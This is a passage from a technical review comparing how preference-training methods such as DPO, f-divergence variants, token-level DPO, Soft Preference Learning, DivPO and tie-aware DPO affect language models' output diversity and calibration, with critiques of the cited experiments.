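Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 academic subjects. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to the letters A to D with how often the answers were right. The DPO model was less well calibrated than the SFT model. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ in Soft Preference Learning reduced the calibration error, which soon fell below the SFT model's, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's. Models with a ratio slightly above 1 were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model.

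This is good evidence that the balance between entropy and the reference model affects confidence, but a weaker reason to change the training method. Each answer is a single token, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling corrects the loss of diversity well in that case. A developer who wants only better-calibrated multiple-choice answers could keep the DPO model and adjust its temperature on a set of questions with known answers. For long solutions, raising the temperature is riskier because it makes an error more likely at every token. At a temperature of 1.2, the DPO model solved 22% of the hard GSM8K problems in 128 attempts, compared with 43% for Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 1.2.

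## What changing the objective or the pairs shows

Each explanation of why DPO narrows a model's outputs implies a remedy. If reverse KL causes the narrowing, another divergence should help. If the cause is that one coefficient weights both entropy and the reference model, separate weights should help. If the preference pairs favour similar responses, better pairs should be enough without changing the loss. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, so their results also test the explanations, although few of the experiments isolate one cause.

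### Replacing reverse KL

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived DPO losses for other members of the f-divergence family. An f-divergence depends on the ratio $u(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ through a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\big(u(y)\big)$$

Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives forward KL. If $\beta$ times this divergence replaces the KL constraint, the best model satisfies

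$$r(y) = \beta f'\big(u(y)\big) + \lambda - a(y)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$, the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $a(y)$ keeps them from becoming negative. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as $\beta \log Z$ does in DPO. The term $a(y)$ would not cancel, but it is zero for every response with a positive probability. Wang and colleagues therefore require that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at $u = 0$, which rules out zero probabilities at the optimum as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. The loss on a pair is then

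$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

The condition holds for forward KL, for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, and for the α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at $\alpha = 0$ to forward KL at $\alpha = 1$. The chi-squared divergence fails because its slope is finite at zero, so the optimum can give a low-reward response zero probability. This is why Huang and colleagues had to keep a logarithm alongside their chi-squared penalty.

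To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the public dialogue dataset Anthropic HH and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The second column of the table, calculated from the formula above, gives the optimal probability, at $\beta = 0.1$, of a response that 20% of labels favour, when the reference model gives it and its rival equal probability. The other columns are the paper's measurements at a temperature of 1. Accuracy presumably means the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks in the labelled order, so guessing would score about 50%. Self-BLEU measures overlap between samples, so a lower value means more variety.

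| Divergence | Optimal share of the 20% response | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 0.0001% | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | under 0.0001% | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, 0.3 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 0.9% | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α-divergence, 0.7 | 1.8% | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 3.5% | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

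The measured variety closely follows the calculated targets. Jensen–Shannon behaves almost exactly like reverse KL, and variety then rises steadily towards forward KL. But accuracy falls from 17 points above guessing to 4, so the most varied model learned very little from the preferences.

One reason may be that the same $\beta$ lets the model move much further from the reference model under some divergences than under others. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response keeps its reference probability. A pair barely affects training once its margin reaches 5. Under forward KL, this happens when the rejected response is 51 times less likely than under the reference model. Under reverse KL, the rejected response must become about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely. The forward KL model may therefore be varied simply because it stayed near the reference model. A fairer comparison would adjust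 $\beta$ separately for each divergence and compare variety at equal accuracy, but the table has only one row per divergence and no row for the reference model.

A separate experiment in the paper varies $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tracks calibration error. The error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger $\beta$. Wang and colleagues also prove that the calibration errors of two models differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence exceeds 0.125, far below the values trained models reach.

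### Forward KL at every token

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the two responses, so it does not directly limit how the model redistributes probability among the other tokens at each position. For example, suppose the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the rejected response contains the third. The trained model might move to 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, or to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The rejected token's log-ratio is the same in both cases, so the DPO loss does not distinguish between them. The forward KL from the reference model is 0.14 in the first case and 1.37 in the second.

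Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add this missing information to the loss. For each response, they compute the forward KL between the reference and trained models' next-token distributions at every position, and sum over positions:

$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

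The first version of TDPO, TDPO₁, subtracts $\beta\,(D(y_l) - D(y_w))$ from the DPO margin. This term discourages drift along the rejected response but rewards it along the chosen one. The second version, TDPO₂, multiplies this difference by 0.5 and blocks the gradient through $D(y_w)$, so the term no longer rewards drift along the chosen response.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues tests the view that the constraint is too weak as trained. They derive TDPO₁ from an objective that still contains reverse KL, so if reverse KL itself caused the narrowing, TDPO₁ should narrow the model's outputs too. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the same dialogue data as Wang and colleagues and measured entropy over 25 samples per prompt.

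| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO₁ has the higher entropy of forward KL without its loss of accuracy, which favours a weak constraint over reverse KL as the explanation. The claim that TDPO₂ improves accuracy by 8 points depends on an unusually weak DPO baseline. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same base model and dataset, DPO scored 67.2%, almost exactly TDPO₂'s score. The two papers' entropy values also differ too much to be on the same scale. The second paper does confirm the direction of the trade-off, since forward KL again gave higher entropy and lower accuracy than ordinary DPO.

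In a separate experiment on positive film reviews, Zeng and colleagues found that the forward KL grew much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones during DPO. TDPO₂ kept the two closer together, but weights of 1 or more on the new term made the reward harder to improve. Both papers are early, and neither measured differences in meaning or stance, so their results concern variety in words and token probabilities.

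### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft Preference Learning weights entropy by $\alpha$ and the reference model by $\beta$, whereas DPO uses the same weight for both. If sharing a weight causes the narrowing of outputs, raising $\alpha$ alone should restore variety with less loss of quality than sampling the DPO model more randomly.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH dialogue data for 5,000 steps with $\beta = 0.1$ and eight values of $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 (ordinary DPO) to 11. They generated sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts and compared the results with those of the DPO model under four kinds of sampling: temperature scaling alone, and temperature scaling combined with min-p, top-p or top-k. The last three discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set that reaches a given total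 probability.

Plotting three diversity measures against three quality measures gives nine trade-off curves. Soft Preference Learning did better than plain temperature on all nine and better than every sampling method on six. In example two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. Raising its temperature to 1.4 increased variety but also produced many strings that were not words, while Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 increased variety with much less damage to the text.

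The nine comparisons provide less independent evidence than nine separate tests would. One quality measure is the cross-entropy to the reference model, which is part of the training objective. Another is the score from a reward model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Only Arena-Hard, which uses 500 user requests and GPT-4o mini as the judge, tests quality on other material. The diversity measures also have problems. The judge model rated the content of responses at the highest temperatures as less diverse, so garbled text can lower a score that is meant to rise with temperature.

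### Whole responses and single tokens

Slocum and colleagues attribute the better trade-off to their objective acting like a temperature on whole responses rather than on single tokens. In the example below, a response starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A, the model continues with C 70% of the time and D 30%. After B, it stops.

| Response | Original probability | Temperature 2 on each token | Temperature 2 on whole responses |
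|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| A, then D | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| B | 40% | 45% | 37% |

Scaling each token makes B the most likely response, because "A, then C" loses probability at two steps and B at only one. Scaling whole responses never changes their order from most to least likely.

But preserving the order does not guarantee fluency. Suppose that at some position one sensible token has a probability of 99% and a thousand nonsensical tokens split the other 1% equally. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of nonsense there to 32%. If every position had this distribution regardless of the earlier tokens, scaling whole responses would give the same result as scaling tokens. The two methods differ only when later distributions depend on earlier choices, in which case whole-response scaling gives extra weight to tokens that many continuations can follow. If a model becomes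 less certain after a nonsensical token, exact scaling of whole responses could even make nonsense more common than token scaling does.

The trained models are therefore probably fluent because training starts from a fluent model and compares fluent responses. Their fluency may also reflect how far they moved from the reference model. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the highest setting in the experiment, two responses that are equally likely under the reference model reach a margin of 5 when their log-probabilities under the trained model differ by 4.5. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ needs a difference of 50. DPO with $\beta = 1.1$ would also need only 4.5, but Slocum and colleagues did not train a model with that setting.

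They also ran DPO with α-divergences, from reverse to forward KL, as another baseline. Beyond forward KL, the outputs were incoherent, so a divergence that favours coverage more strongly does not give unlimited variety.

### Rare good responses against common poor ones

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but change how they choose the pairs. Developers who build pairs with a reward model usually sample many responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) instead uses the most unusual of the responses with rewards near the top as the chosen response, and the most typical of those near the bottom as the rejected response.

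A threshold $\rho$ sets how far a response's reward can be from the highest or lowest for its prompt while the response still qualifies as chosen or rejected. If the rewards for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 20%, any response with a reward of at least 8 can be the chosen one and any with a reward of at most 2 can be the rejected one. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. Lanchantin and colleagues identified unusual responses by their low probability under the model, their infrequent words, or the judgement of another language model.

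The first task was to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and give them in a fixed data format called JSON. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO used pairs of validly formatted and invalid outputs. Online training generates new pairs from the current model during training. Each model generated 10,000 outputs after training. The variety column shows the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

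| Training | Variety | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT on valid outputs | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The figure of 45.6% more diverse attributes in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO and online DPO. In relative terms, online DivPO produced more than six times as much variety as online DPO.

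In the online DPO experiment, every valid output had the same reward, so the KL-constrained optimum would keep the starting model's proportions among them for any value of $\beta$, but variety fell by almost two thirds. Part of the fall is an artefact, because a larger number of valid outputs contains more repeats and the starting model produced fewer than half as many. That could explain the small decline under offline DPO, but probably not the drop to 8.5% under online DPO, since both models produced about the same number of valid outputs. Neither the reverse KL target nor a preference among the personas explains this loss, so it must have arisen during training. The online model also trained for 400 steps and the offline model for only 50, so going online may not account for the whole difference between them.

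In the second task, models listed five words for a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the models on 5,000 titles, sampling 100 responses for each, and tested them on 1,000. The table shows the number of different words among the roughly 80 in sixteen responses to one title, and the share of comparisons in which a reward model preferred the trained model's list to the starting model's.

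| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.8 | – |
| SFT on the best response | 22.8 | 83% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 1\%$ | 26.2 | 88% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 20\%$ | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 72.1 | 40% |

In the DivPO rows, a response counts as unusual if it has low probability. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO. The paper's summary reports this figure and claims similar win rates, but the win rates are not similar at this setting. They do match at $\rho = 10\%$, where the gain is about three words, or 10%. Even that gain is uncertain, because DivPO with $\rho = 1\%$ is nearly the same procedure as DPO yet differs from it by five words. The steady rise in distinct words as $\rho$ increases is more convincing than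 any single comparison.

This study did vary both DPO's $\beta$ and the starting model's temperature. At any given reward score, DivPO's outputs were at least as varied as those of every baseline. Raising $\beta$ therefore did not do as well as changing the pairs, although the same reward model both selected the pairs and scored the results.

SFT on the highest-scoring response, which used no KL constraint and no rejected responses, reduced output diversity more than DPO did. Training towards the responses a reward model ranks highest can therefore be enough to reduce diversity, and DPO's objective isn't needed to explain the reduction on this task.

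Lanchantin and colleagues also had the original Llama model write a paragraph-long story from each word list. Lists from DivPO at $\rho = 10\%$ led to stories with 737 different words per title, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the original model's own lists. At $\rho = 30\%$ the stories had 814, with a slightly lower reward than the original model's. These results show that more varied lists lead to somewhat more varied stories, but not that a DivPO-trained model would write varied stories itself, since the original model wrote them all.

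### Pairs without a winner

Developers often discard pairs whose responses are about equally good, since DPO needs one response labelled as preferred. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of keeping these pairs in the data.

The optimum keeps the reference model's odds between two responses when each is preferred 50% of the time, so tied pairs should keep the model close to the reference. But ordinary DPO still labels one response in each tied pair as preferred, so this works only if the labels on similar pairs conflict and roughly cancel.

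For translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a DPO model's implicit reward to find the closest pair for each prompt. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the models closer to the reference in KL but made them worse at the task at nearly every level of KL, so the effect was not just that of a larger $\beta$.

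The paper's alternative is to replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows a tie. In the Rao–Kupper version, with implicit-reward margin $m$, the probabilities are

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(m - c), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m - c) - \sigma(-m - c)$$

Chen and colleagues set $c = \log 3$, so that two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, loses 4% and ties 25%. The loss on a single tied pair is lowest at a margin of 0, whereas the loss on a single pair with a winner has no minimum at any finite margin. A second version, due to Davidson, works similarly. With either version, tied pairs strengthened the regularisation without the drop in performance.

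These experiments support the view that one-sided labels weaken the implicit constraint, because the model stayed closer to the reference when the labels were not one-sided. But Chen and colleagues measured KL and task quality, not diversity. A tie also preserves the existing odds, however lopsided, so it does not raise the probability of a rare response.

### Several successful actions from one situation

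The variants so far change either the loss or the pairs. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) change both in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, and test the changes separately and together. They work with agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent that has learned only one way to buy a laptop charger online, for example, fails if that way becomes unavailable.

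To build the data, Ko and colleagues returned to a point in the middle of a successful run and asked a much larger expert model for different actions there. The expert continued the task from each action, and they labelled the action a success or a failure based on the outcome. This produced comparisons between actions in the same situation, 56% of which came from the second half of a run. When they instead compared separately sampled runs, 79% of the comparisons fell within the first fifth of a run.

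Their method uses the ordinary DPO loss when a success is paired with a failure. For two successes, the loss has a finite target, found by raising the reference model's probabilities for the successful actions to a power and rescaling them. With the default power of 0.5, two successful actions with reference probabilities in the ratio 80 to 20 get a target of 67 to 33. A power of 0 would make the target probabilities equal, and a power of 1 would keep the reference ratio. As with ties, the loss does not keep widening the gap between two good actions, but here it can also narrow a gap that the reference model already has.

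Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each combination of pairs and loss on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, and BabaIsAI, a set of puzzles in which the agent can change the rules. They measured coverage as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

With the DPO loss, the new pairs raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI, but their effect on BabyAI coverage was mixed. With the new loss, the same pairs raised success by 5 and 16 points and coverage by 0.06 and 0.12. The new loss improved both success and coverage whichever pairs it used. So in these tasks, better pairs mainly increased success, while the new loss did more to preserve alternative strategies.

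The coverage measure partly reflects skill. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts, each time with a different strategy, scores 0.5. If it later succeeds in 60% of its attempts, still without repeating a strategy, it scores 0.6, although its successes are no more varied. The expert's actions may also have taught the small model new strategies, in which case part of the gain comes from new knowledge rather than from variety that survived training.

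Ko and colleagues report that the combined method had the highest success and coverage on both benchmarks and on WebShop, a simulated shop, ahead of DPO and adapted versions of DivPO and of DPO with ties. All the methods learned from the same set of actions, which makes the comparison fair in one respect but may put DivPO at a disadvantage. DivPO was designed to pick from a large pool of responses, and a single decision point probably offers only a few.

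### Why a remedy does not identify the cause

DivPO's success with an unchanged loss might suggest that the usual pairs are what narrows a model. But changing the pairs changes the implicit reward, and with it the optimum. As an idealisation, suppose that choosing improbable responses has the same effect as adding $-c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, where $c$ is the strength of the selection. The optimum becomes

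$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 - c/\beta} \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the formula for typicality bias with the sign reversed. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$, the exponent on the reference model is 0.5, the same as in Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 2\beta$. Three equally good responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have optimal probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. At $c = 0.1$ all three would be equally likely.

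A developer can therefore reduce the reference model's influence through either the pairs or the loss, but success with either doesn't show what caused the narrowing. DivPO could offset narrowing that came from the reference model, the KL-constrained target or the training process. Soft Preference Learning also amplifies rewards less, because it divides them by $\alpha$, whereas in this idealisation DivPO still divides them by $\beta$. On contested questions, where the rewards themselves reflect a majority view, Soft Preference Learning's separate weights address this amplification, but DivPO's preference for rare wording may not.

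Changes to the divergence or the entropy weight are similarly ambiguous, because both can also reduce how far the model moves. Comparisons that hold something fixed give the most specific evidence. Online DPO lost variety among equally rewarded personas, which points to the training process. The agent experiments tested each of two kinds of pairs with each of two loss functions, and the loss function had a more consistent effect on coverage than the kind of pairs.

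It is not possible to rank the methods from these papers, since they used different models and measured different things.

| Method | Model | Measure of variety | Compared directly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other divergences | GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B | Entropy and word overlap | DPO, PPO |
| Forward KL per token | GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B | Entropy | DPO, forward KL |
| Soft Preference Learning | Mistral 7B | Embeddings and a judge model | DPO with four kinds of sampling, other divergences |
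| DivPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Different words or attributes | SFT, DPO at several values of $\beta$ |
| Ties | BLOOMZ 7B, Pythia 2.8B | None (KL only) | DPO |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | Qwen3 1.7B | Distinct successful strategies | DPO, DivPO, ties |

No experiment in the table compares Soft Preference Learning, the clearest example of changing only the loss, with DivPO, the clearest example of changing only the pairs. The result of such a comparison could depend on how diversity is measured. DivPO selects for unusual words or improbable text, and its tests mostly count different words, so its advantage on that measure might disappear on a test of meaning or viewpoint.
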